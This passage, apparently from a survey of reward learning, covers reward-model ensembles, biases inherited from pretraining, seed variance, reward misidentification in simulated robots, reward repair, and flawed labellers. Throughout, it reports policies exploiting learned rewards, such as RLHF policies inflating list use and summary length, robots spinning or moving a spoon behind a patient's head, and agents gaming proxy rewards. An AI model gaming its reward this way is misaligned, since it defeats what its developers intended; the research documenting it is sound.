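The choice of combining rule mattered little, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. Because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was judging, the researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on them, as a judge. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models. Varying the pretraining seed was significantly better than varying the fine-tuning seed for summaries but not for replies. It also takes far more compute, since it requires five pretraining runs.

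Ensembles helped in reinforcement learning too, but they did not stop policies from exploiting the reward. With the smallest reward models on the summary task, cutting the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score from −0.40 to −1.78 for single models. For ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds and were combined by the median, the score fell from −0.35 to −0.87.

The ensemble did not remove the errors that all five reward models shared. In the training data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies were in list form. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the share was about 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. An ensemble indicates uncertainty only where its members disagree,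 and far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong way, even if they were trained with different seeds.

### Ten heads on one backbone

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured disagreement with less computation. They trained one reward model from Google's Gemma 2B on about 50,000 comparisons. Then they froze the language model and trained the original output layer, or head, in parallel with nine new ones. Each head is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 internal numbers, so only 20,480 weights could differ across the ten heads.

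On standard test prompts, the variance of the ten scores for the same preferred answer averaged more than 4. That is a typical spread of about two points, enough to turn an even preference into a strong one. The difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers also varied across heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

Banerjee and colleagues describe the ten heads as independently trained, but the heads share a backbone, so their disagreement leaves out any variation that comes from pretraining or from fine-tuning the whole network. In T5, pretraining was the larger source of disagreement. Much of the spread they did measure may be left over from the random starting weights. When the features are fixed, the Bradley-Terry loss has no separate local minima where different heads could get stuck, so long training should bring the heads closer together. These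 heads trained for only half a pass through the data, at a learning rate so low that each weight could move by only about 0.01, roughly the size of a typical starting weight in a layer this wide.

They then made training more cautious by multiplying the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its ten scores. Of 80 GPT-2 policies trained the ordinary way, 29% ended up worse than the starting model according to a larger reward model. With the variable penalty, only 5% did, and the average result was about the same. Part of this benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall, since the average variance is well above 1. All the policies also used the same ten heads, so the 80 repetitions show the effect of chance in policy training but not in reward training.

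### The pretrained model leaves its own preferences

Changing the pretrained model makes a larger difference than changing the seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score a list of one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". Earlier work scored the whole vocabulary with two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The top-scoring word was "Freedom" for the model built on Llama and "Love" for the one built on Gemma.

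The pattern was already present in the language models' word probabilities before any preference training. For any two language models, the reward that would turn the first into the second can be calculated, and it is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Christian and colleagues calculated this reward for Gemma and Llama, giving less weight to words that neither model would produce. In all 21 pairings of model sizes, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

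The researchers trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama, using identical data and settings, to see whether preference data would remove the difference. The gap narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. More data made the final gap smaller, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured relationships even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with the other two did not close even with that much data.

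One-word answers are a narrow test. The controlled runs also used fixed seeds, so small differences between dataset sizes could be noise. But the pattern appears across several developers, model sizes and datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. An ensemble of Llama models with different seeds would therefore average over the seeds but keep the Llama preference.

The choice of pretrained model also affects accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Replacing the popular Llama 3 models with the best alternative of similar size raised scores by 3 to 14%. The base model's stage of training mattered about as much. A reward model built on the raw 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 72.9, and one built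 on a version trained to follow instructions scored 84.2. Starting from versions with further preference or reinforcement training lowered the score by 3 to 5%. Most of these differences are much larger than the one-point spread between seeds in Eisenstein and colleagues' study, although a 3% gain from a single run is less certain.

### How many runs does a claim need?

To compare the average results of two methods, a standard rule of thumb is

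n ≈ 16 · (s/δ)²

runs of each method, where s is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. For the largest T5 models judging assistant replies, s was 0.6 points of accuracy. Detecting a one-point improvement would take about 6 runs per method, and a half-point improvement about 23.

The number of training runs needed to detect an improvement can differ greatly between parts of the same test. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of how to collect preference data efficiently, trained its reward model with five seeds. The spread in scores was about 0.011 on the whole of RewardBench 2, but 0.072 on a part that tests subtle differences between answers. If these are standard deviations, a handful of runs would be enough to detect an overall gain of 0.03, but detecting the same gain on that part would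 take about 90.

Occasional failures are harder to detect than differences in average performance. If a method fails in one run out of ten, three runs will show no failures 73% of the time, and ten runs will show none 35% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Showing that one method is more stable than another also takes many runs. With ten runs each, one standard deviation must be about twice the other for the difference to be statistically significant.

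The error bars that papers usually report often reflect only the limited number of test questions, so they don't replace repeated training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as the error bar from the test questions. A small test also adds noise even when the model stays fixed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests had only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer added about 3 points.

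Which stage is repeated also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 models come from only five pretraining runs, so a conclusion about pretraining seeds rests on five cases. A claim about learned rewards in general needs evidence from several pretrained models, however many seeds each one gets. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reran every stage of five training procedures with three seeds on each of three language models. Training directly on preferences generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but whether that stability lasted through later reinforcement learning depended on the language model.

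## Why can a reward predict preferences well and still teach the wrong behaviour?

Repeating a training run with new seeds can reveal differences in the learned reward that arise by chance, but not a mistake that every run makes. If the recorded behaviour contains a misleading pattern, all the reward models can learn it and still predict held-out preferences well, because the held-out pairs contain the same pattern. Tien, He and colleagues studied this failure in simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They call it reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward has a low error on test comparisons but a policy trained on it does badly under the true reward.

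### What a reward model can confuse

The true reward depends on causal features, such as the distance from a robot's fingertip to its target. Nuisance features, such as the speed of a joint, have no effect on the true reward but may correlate with it. The correlation can come from a shared cause or from the way researchers collected the data. Some causal features that influence the labeller's answers may be missing from the reward model's input. Noise and bias in the labeller's judgement also affect the answers.

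Training a reward model favours any input that helps predict people's preferences, whether or not it causes them. While a nuisance feature is correlated with a causal one, relying on it doesn't make the predictions worse. A policy trained on the learned reward can then change the nuisance feature alone, which breaks the correlation.

### High accuracy, poor policies

The main experiment used Reacher and two tasks in which a robot helps a person. In Feeding, the robot brings a spoonful of food to the person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the person's arm.

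To get varied behaviour, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They recorded 324 episodes and had a synthetic labeller that made no errors compare every possible pair, which gave 52,326 preferences. Another 60 episodes gave 1,770 test pairs. The training data are less varied than the number of preferences suggests, because all 52,326 comparisons come from the same 324 mixtures of expert and random behaviour.

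The reward model's input included everything needed to work out the true reward. The table gives averages over three seeds. Its last two columns show the total learned reward earned by two policies, one trained on the learned reward and one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward | Learned reward of the first policy | Learned reward of the second policy |
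|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

Reinforcement learning sometimes fails to find good behaviour even with a perfect reward, so a bad policy alone doesn't prove that the reward is bad. The last two columns rule out a failed search here. If the search had failed, the good policy would earn more of the learned reward than the policy the search found. It earns less in all three tasks, so the search did maximise the learned reward, and the fault is in the reward itself.

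The same test led to the opposite conclusion for Half Cheetah, a simulated running task. Under the reward learned from 52,326 preferences, the good policy scored 816 and the newly trained one only 191. Tien and colleagues therefore attribute the poor result to reinforcement learning. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input.

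### Behind the patient's head

The Feeding error is easiest to see along a single line running from in front of the face to behind the head. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front and positive behind. Ignoring the other parts of the task, the true reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. In front of the face, −|d| equals d, so a reward of d fits just as well:

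| Spoon position | True reward, −\|d\| | Mistaken reward, d |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

In most of the recorded episodes, the spoon approached from the front, where the two formulas make identical predictions. The reward model learned something close to the mistaken formula. Its output kept rising, instead of starting to fall, as the spoon moved past the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon toward the back of the head.

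In Reacher, the trained arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model had correctly scored an episode with a folded arm below one that reached the target. But in the recordings, higher joint speeds went with slightly higher true reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. If each unit of speed adds 0.01 to the reward, a speed of 5 adds only 0.05, which hardly affects any comparison in the test set. A speed of 500 adds 5 at every step, which can outweigh everything else.

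The test pairs come from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training pairs, and random actions are unlikely to produce a long, fast spin. Test accuracy is therefore an average over ordinary behaviour, but reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour with the highest learned reward, even if it is unlike anything in the test pairs.

### Would more data or a larger network help?

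Tien and colleagues repeated the main experiment with fewer preferences. Each cell gives test accuracy, then the success rate of the resulting policy.

| Task | 780 preferences | 7,140 preferences | 52,326 preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9%, 4% | 96.2%, 5% | 96.6%, 10% |
| Feeding | 89.1%, 6% | 96.0%, 44% | 97.6%, 60% |
| Itch Scratching | 86.9%, 0% | 91.8%, 0.3% | 92.8%, 1% |

More data clearly helped in Feeding but had almost no effect in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the success rate rose slightly, but the true return fell from −13.3 with the smallest dataset to −42.7 with the largest, compared with −5.6 for the good policy.

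Larger reward networks steadily improved performance only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the same amount of data, performance first improved as the network grew, then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 preferences, larger networks did worse. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward more closely on the recorded behaviour but less closely on the behaviour the policy later produced.

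### Features that mislead and features that are missing

Removing nuisance features from the reward model's input improved performance greatly in Reacher. These features were eight numbers describing the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's position. Performance fell almost linearly as more of them were included. Without the joint speeds, the model could no longer reward spinning directly.

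Removing nuisance features did not help in Feeding, because the reward model misused a causal feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. This remedy also requires knowing which features matter, and in many tasks that is a large part of writing the reward by hand.

Hiding causal features did more damage. When the reward model could not observe what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had full information. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the robot could feed the person without observing the food, but the reward model had to observe it to learn what the labeller was judging.

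The 97% is also far above the 60% in the main experiment, although both reward models had full information. A larger reward network probably explains the difference. If so, the smaller network partly caused the Feeding failure in the main experiment, and that failure is weaker evidence of a general problem than the failures in the other two tasks.

The Itch Scratching task remained difficult even with more data, a larger network, no nuisance features, perfect labels and full information. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model received all the measurements needed to detect a scratch but did not learn to combine them. When Tien and colleagues added one input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred, performance rose sharply. They suspect that the network learns simple patterns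 involving a few variables, which are useful throughout an episode, instead of a rule in which each variable matters only in certain situations.

### A few wrong labels

Noise in the labels also led to much worse policies, often without lowering test accuracy. Tien and colleagues tested labellers who chose between episodes with Bradley-Terry probabilities, gave more weight to the end of an episode, skipped pairs in which both episodes were poor, or made a mistake one time in ten.

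The Bradley-Terry labeller got fewer than 3% of pairs wrong. Such errors fall mostly on pairs with nearly equal returns, but they still degraded the policy, and adding more data with the same error rate appeared to make it worse. Noise and nuisance features together did more harm than either alone.

Validation accuracy was a poor guide to which reward model to use. A model with 99.5% accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 98.5% that had trained on less data.

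### Asking about what the policy does now

One way to keep a policy close to the recorded behaviour is to penalise it for departing from it. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish recorded behaviour from the policy's, used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and subtracted a penalty based on that estimate from the reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. The classifier stayed fixed while the policy trained, so the policy could exploit the classifier's mistakes as well as the reward model's.

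Collecting new preferences is a more direct response. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues took ten episodes from the latest policy in each round, compared them with one another and with the original recordings, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

This is surprising, because the labeller now saw the bad behaviour directly. Part of the reason may be that each round continued from the previous round's policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested that choice in small language models, with a larger reward model in place of human labellers. Each of the four rounds used new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Policies that restarted from the original model improved from round to round. Policies that continued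 from the previous round became less varied, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results by restarting the policy each round and training the reward model on the comparisons from every round. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a gap between the learned and true scores remained.

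The choice of questions matters too. PEBBLE and similar methods often ask about clips on which several reward models disagree. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in a simple navigation task that many of these clips showed places the current agent no longer visited. Their method chooses clips at random from recent episodes, usually the last ten, and trains the agent more often on recent experience. With the same number of preferences, it outperformed PEBBLE on six simulated movement tasks. Drawing the clips for 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store of past behaviour made the results worse.

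However, focusing on recent behaviour has a drawback. In some tasks, progress stalled when the labeller stopped receiving questions, as one would expect if the reward were accurate mainly near the behaviour the labeller had just judged.

### When the recordings cannot separate two goals

In offline learning, the learner cannot ask people about new behaviour. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built gridworlds in which the recordings can suggest a wrong goal. In one, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water signals success, but the water also settles when the agent stands still anywhere else.

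Choosing the pairs expected to reveal most about the reward did not reliably help. In the simplest gridworld, it earned an average return of 7.3, compared with 12.9 for ordinary preference learning. Chen and colleagues instead sorted whole episodes into a single ranking, choosing the episode whose place in the ranking would be most informative. If every answer is correct, sorting 20 episodes takes at most 69 questions and gives the order of all 190 pairs. With the same number of questions, their method earned 18.1, and it had the highest average in five of the six gridworlds. The evidence is modest because each method was run with only five seeds. The methods differed mainly in how often a run learned the wrong goal. Sorting also has a drawback, because one wrong answer can misplace an episode and make many pairs wrong.

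Sometimes every comparison in the training data fits two explanations of what people prefer. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) gave a robot tasks that involved handling the larger of two cubes. In each task's training data, the larger cube was always the same colour. For a reward model trained on images of the pulling task, accuracy fell from 100% to 5% when they swapped the colours. Accuracy so far below 50% shows that the model was relying on colour rather than size. In a version that used measurements instead of images, increasing the number of preferences per task from 200 to 2,000 barely improved ordinary reward models.

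Hwang and colleagues added a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method converts the reason into a direction in the model's internal representation. It trains the model to predict the preference from the part of an episode's representation that lies along that direction, and discourages it from using the rest. On four image-based tasks, the best version was 96 to 100% accurate after the colour swap, compared with 53 to 87% for a model that learned all four tasks without reasons.

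Part of the improvement over single-task training came from the other tasks. The larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two, which is evidence that colour doesn't explain the preferences, even without the reasons. A program generated the reasons, which were always correct, whereas a person who misjudges their own motives could steer the reward toward the wrong feature.

### Repairing a reward where it is wrong

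Another approach starts with a flawed handwritten reward, known as a proxy, and uses preferences to correct it. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) add a learned correction to the proxy and train the sum with the usual preference loss. This worked well in robot tasks where the proxy already rewarded, for example, moving the gripper toward an object.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the same sum for proxies that lead to very bad behaviour. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, compares episodes from the current policy with episodes from a reference policy, which can be mediocre. After each batch of preferences, it learns a correction g and trains a new policy on the proxy plus g. The loss for g is

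loss = preference loss + λ₁ · average of ( g(A)² + g(B)² ) + λ₂ · average of g(W)²

The first average covers pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly, and penalizes any change to their rewards. The second covers pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, and penalizes changes to the reward of W, the preferred episode, so the method tends to lower the other episode's reward instead. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

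Suppose the proxy gives options A, B and C rewards of 5, 4 and 2, while their true values are 0, 3 and 1. The agent picks A, the reference policy picks C, and the labeller prefers C. Lowering A's reward below 2 fits this preference and makes the agent choose B, the best option. Raising C's reward above 5 would also fit the preference, but the agent would copy the reference policy and never try B.

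Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a gridworld where an agent waters tomatoes. The traffic proxy rewarded average speed, so the self-driving cars blocked a motorway entrance to keep other cars out. In the gridworld, the proxy rewarded the agent for standing at a sprinkler that made dry tomatoes look watered.

After two rounds of preferences, the repaired reward produced better policies than every alternative in three of the environments. In traffic control, preference learning from scratch did equally well. In a rerun with nine seeds, no alternative was significantly better than the repaired reward in any environment after the first round. The method still needs a lot of labels, as each round used 361 preferences in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic.

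The tomato world also shows how learning from scratch can go wrong even when the labeller keeps judging new behaviour. The labeller always preferred episodes that visited more tomatoes. After 1,800 preferences, the learned reward gave the agent credit for entering any square with a tomato, whereas the true reward gives credit only for the first visit to each one. The agent therefore stayed at a single tomato.

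Cao and colleagues' method failed there for a different reason. The proxy sent the agent to the sprinkler, so the comparisons covered only the tomatoes along that route, and the correction never reached the rest of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got more useful contrasts by comparing the agent with a reference policy, and even a randomly initialised one worked about as well as the usual one.

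The repair still depends on the proxy containing some useful information. With a random network as the proxy, the method did not perform well in the tomato world. It also did worse there with much noisier labels. All the labels in these tests came from programs.

The method also doesn't always find the best policy. If the agent's new policy beats the reference policy and the proxy already ranks the two correctly, the loss changes the reward little, even if the agent hasn't tried a better policy. In the insulin task, a policy trained on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually got worse, probably because it reached behaviour that none of the comparisons had covered.

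## How much depends on who answers and how the question is put?

Most of the experiments so far, including the tests of reward repair, used labels from a program that compared the true returns of two clips. Human labellers make mistakes, get tired and apply their own standards, and they can judge only what a clip shows. The labeller and the question can therefore change the learned reward, just as the random seed can, and several research groups have deliberately varied them.

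### Six simulated teachers

The benchmark *B-Pref* replaces the usual synthetic labeller with six simulated "teachers". One always picks the clip with the higher true return, and each of the others departs from this ideal in one way:

- The random teacher picks clips with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it often errs when two returns are close.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate, however obvious the right one is.
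- The skipping teacher discards pairs in which neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.
- The indifferent teacher calls a tie when the two returns are close.
- The short-sighted teacher gives more weight to later steps.

For a clip of n steps, the short-sighted teacher multiplies the reward at step t by γⁿ⁻ᵗ. With γ = 0.5, the weights in a four-step clip are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Suppose one clip shows the robot arm closing in on its target, with rewards of −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, and another shows it drifting away, with rewards of −0.1, −0.2, −0.6 and −0.8. The ideal teacher prefers the clip of the arm drifting away, because its return is −1.7 rather than −2.0. The short-sighted teacher prefers the clip of the arm closing in, because its weighted return is −0.65 rather than −1.16.

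The benchmark's developers compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE did better on most of them. Both methods worked fairly well with the ideal, skipping and indifferent teachers, whose labels are correct, but often did badly with the random and mistaken ones. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains on labels such as 95% instead of 100%, did not help.

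On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the skipping and indifferent teachers were more useful than the ideal one, even though the ideal teacher never errs. This is probably because the ideal teacher always picks a winner. Even when two clips are almost equally good, it gives a full-strength label, and the loss then pushes their rewards apart.

### Which clips, and how long?

*B-Pref* also compares rules for choosing the pairs. On the four-legged task, asking about pairs on which the reward model was uncertain worked better than asking about random pairs. Choosing pairs that covered the recorded behaviour evenly was slower than random choice and worked no better. The uncertain pairs included more ties but were still more informative for the reward model. Doubling or halving the number of questions at the start, while keeping the total fixed, made little difference.

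Christiano and colleagues had tested a similar rule, picking the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most, and found less support for it. In some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. They called the rule a crude approximation, since the ideal would be to pick pairs by how much an answer would improve the learned reward. The rule may have done worse partly because many such clips show places the agent no longer visits, as Hu and colleagues later found.

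Clip length mattered more consistently. When Christiano and colleagues used comparisons of single frames instead of clips, performance on the robot tasks fell sharply, and they estimated that matching the original results would take many more comparisons. A program made the comparisons in these tests, so confusion among human labellers can't explain the drop. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison, though less per frame.

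Viewing time also matters when people do the labelling. Labellers needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain clip length, the time they needed grew in proportion to that length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which the time grew proportionally. That length may still have been too short for the Atari game Qbert, where clips are hard to follow and the agent trained on human labels never passed the first level.

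Another test replaced the comparison with the exact total reward of each clip. This gives the reward model strictly more information, but it worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards vary so widely in size that the totals are hard to fit. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced every reward to roughly its sign, neither method was consistently better.

Christiano and colleagues also changed the tasks to suit the labellers. The standard robot tasks penalise large motor torques, which nobody can see in a video, so they removed the penalty from the true reward. This made the comparison with human labels fairer, but it also meant that the experiments left out a kind of goal that people cannot teach by comparing videos.

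### A crowd against a program

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. For each task, some agents learned from the ideal program's labels and others from a crowd's. For the crowd labels, fifty people judged every pair and the majority answer was used. Each agent learned from 1,000 labels over ten rounds, with ten seeds per setting.

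The scores below compare the true reward the agents earned with what an agent trained directly on the true reward earned at the same stage of training. The crowd's score comes first in each cell.

| Task | Soon after the first round | Up to the last round | After the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.59, 0.60 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.80, 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01, 0.96 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.53, 0.60 |

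In the first round, the crowd and the program judged the same clips, and the crowd's labels produced better agents. A score near 1 means little at that point, because the agent trained on the true reward had also barely started learning. Agents trained on the two kinds of label then performed similarly until the last round, after which those trained on the program's labels did better.

Metcalf and colleagues think that people struggle to guide an agent once all its behaviour looks nearly right. The labels only partly support this. For walking, the crowd agreed less with the program in the last two rounds. For standing and running, agreement rose slightly at the end, yet those agents also fell behind. The score uses a formula that the crowd never saw, so some of the gap may reflect their different idea of the task. For example, the robot that the crowd taught to walk ran instead, with both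 feet off the ground at once.

Training only on pairs where the crowd largely agreed did not improve the agents much. The majority vote of 50 people is also far more consistent than labels from the one or two people most projects can afford, so the gap between human and synthetic labels may usually be wider than it was here.

Christiano and colleagues found that on Atari games, human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels generated from the game's true score. They suggest that the contractors made errors, disagreed with one another and labelled at uneven rates, which bunched the labels around a few stages of the agent's behaviour. In the racing game Enduro, however, human labels worked better than synthetic ones. Random driving rarely overtakes another car, so a new agent can learn almost nothing from the true score, whereas people preferred clips that showed any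 progress toward overtaking. These human results come from one run per game.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The mistaken teacher errs equally often on every pair. People are more likely to confuse clips that look alike, or to miss a detail that is hard to see. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the chance of a wrong label depend on the clips. If N(A, B) is the chance that the label flips, the chance of preferring A becomes

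P(A preferred to B) · (1 − N(A, B)) + P(B preferred to A) · N(A, B)

Under uniform noise, N is the same for every pair. Another version makes N larger for more similar clips by setting it to 1/D², capped at 1, where D is the distance between the two clips. A third flips the label when the current reward model gives both clips nearly equal returns, and some versions mix two patterns.

Most of the tests used RIME, a method designed for noisy labels. It keeps a label if the reward model's prediction roughly agrees with it, and reverses labels that look wrong. If the model gives A a 95% chance of being preferred to B, a label of B has a loss of 3.0, which stands out. If the model gives A only 52%, a wrong label has a loss of 0.73 and a right one 0.65, so RIME has almost no basis for telling them apart.

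The table shows the average true return at the end of training over five runs, for a running robot and a walking one.

| Which labels are wrong | Running, 10% wrong | Running, 40% wrong | Walking, 10% wrong | Walking, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with equal chance | 652 | 309 | 848 | 120 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 585 | 270 | 777 | 360 |
| Pairs the reward model scores alike | 550 | 2 | 918 | 113 |
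| A mix of the last two patterns | 562 | 0 | 762 | 170 |

Patterned noise was often worse than uniform noise. With 10% of labels wrong, all three mixed patterns gave lower averages than uniform noise in all three tasks, the third being a four-legged walker. Many of these differences are smaller than the spread between runs, though. With 40% of labels wrong, the walking robot performed better with errors on similar clips than with uniform errors. Li and colleagues explain that similar clips usually have similar returns, so confusing them misleads the reward model less. However, Tien and colleagues found that even errors on nearly equal pairs can degrade a policy.

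Errors on pairs that the reward model scores similarly prevented learning in the running task. This test is severe but not very realistic, because people cannot see the model's predictions and their mistakes would not shift as those predictions change.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to detect wrong labels, including PEBBLE. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the running tests, 63% of the walking tests and 56% of the four-legged ones. Four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME did poorly only in the running task, though Li and colleagues treat these results as evidence against it. SURF was usually the weakest method overall, probably because it uses its own reward model to label extra pairs and so multiplies the teacher's errors.

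The error rate alone is a poor guide to how useful a labeller is. Li and colleagues used versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that interprets images and text, as labellers for a task in which an agent balances a pole on a cart. The smallest version got 46% of pairs wrong, mostly pairs of similar images, and the agent scored −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform noise at the same rate. A larger version got 7% wrong, but its agent scored −158, compared with −22 under uniform noise. The larger versions had one run each, so that reversal may be chance. In a harder task with a robot arm and a football, all the versions got at least 30% of pairs wrong and no agent learned the task.

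### Do people add up rewards?

All these simulated teachers, however flawed, judge clips by the rewards inside them. Their errors are departures from the "partial return" model, the assumption that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues proposed regret instead. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip A is

regret(A) = V\*(first state) − ( R(A) + V\*(last state) )

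where R(A) is the clip's return and V\*(s) is the best return that an agent can expect from state s onward. Regret is therefore the amount of return that the clip's decisions threw away.

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and two clips start five steps from the goal. In one, the agent takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other, two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The agent that approached the goal is now three steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other is seven steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model applies the logistic function to the difference in regret and predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

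The same reasoning applies to the robot arm that closed in on its target. A person who preferred it to the drifting arm might look short-sighted under the partial-return model, but could be judging the arm's decisions.

To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a game in which a van crosses a grid. The van pays for each move, may pick up coins, and earns 50 for reaching its destination or loses 50 for hitting a sheep. The participants gave 1,812 preferences between short clips. The average loss was 0.62 under partial return and 0.57 under regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the partial return model typically assigned a probability of about 54% to the answer people chose, and the regret model about 57%, where guessing gives 50%. Regret fits better but still leaves most of what people did unexplained. Among pairs of clips with the same difference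 in return, people still tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position relative to its start.

The regret and partial-return models both led to nearly optimal driving when there were plenty of preferences, but the regret model did so more often when there were few. Knox and colleagues collected part of the data only to help the partial-return model, by comparing clips that ended early with clips that did not. Without those pairs, the partial-return model produced policies worse than random driving.

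### When the program mistakes advantage for reward

Most reward-learning programs still assume partial return. If people judge by regret, what such a program learns, as Knox and colleagues showed in their 2023 study, approximates the optimal advantage function,

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

where Q\*(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. A clip's regret is minus the sum of its advantages, so the regret model predicts

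P(A preferred to B) = σ( sum of advantages in A − sum of advantages in B )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with advantages where the rewards should be, so the program treats the advantages as rewards.

If the advantages are exact, the mistake does no harm. No action earns more than 0, so the best total from any state is 0, and the agent gets it only by choosing actions with an advantage of 0. Those are exactly the best actions under the true reward, and changing the discount factor applied to the advantages doesn't change which actions are best. The agent may even learn faster, because the advantages are the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V\*. In 100 gridworlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward.

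The problem again arises because comparisons don't determine the constant. In the example with the goal, adding c to every advantage makes a step toward the goal and back worth 2c − 2, so the agent can collect more reward by looping forever if c exceeds 1. A negative constant causes trouble in tasks that the agent should never end, such as patrolling a building. The best loop in such a task has a true total advantage of 0, so even a slightly negative constant makes every loop's total negative and leads the agent to head for the nearest exit.

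Knox and colleagues tested how often this matters in 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds. They compared agents trained on the learned values as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest learned value in each state. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change what the second group does. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the total reward around the most rewarding loop predicted which did better.

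Adding zero-reward steps to clips that end early partly fixes the problem: it moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Subtracting each state's highest value removes the problem completely if people judge by regret. But if they judge by adding up rewards, the subtraction changes the goal, so Knox and colleagues advise against it.

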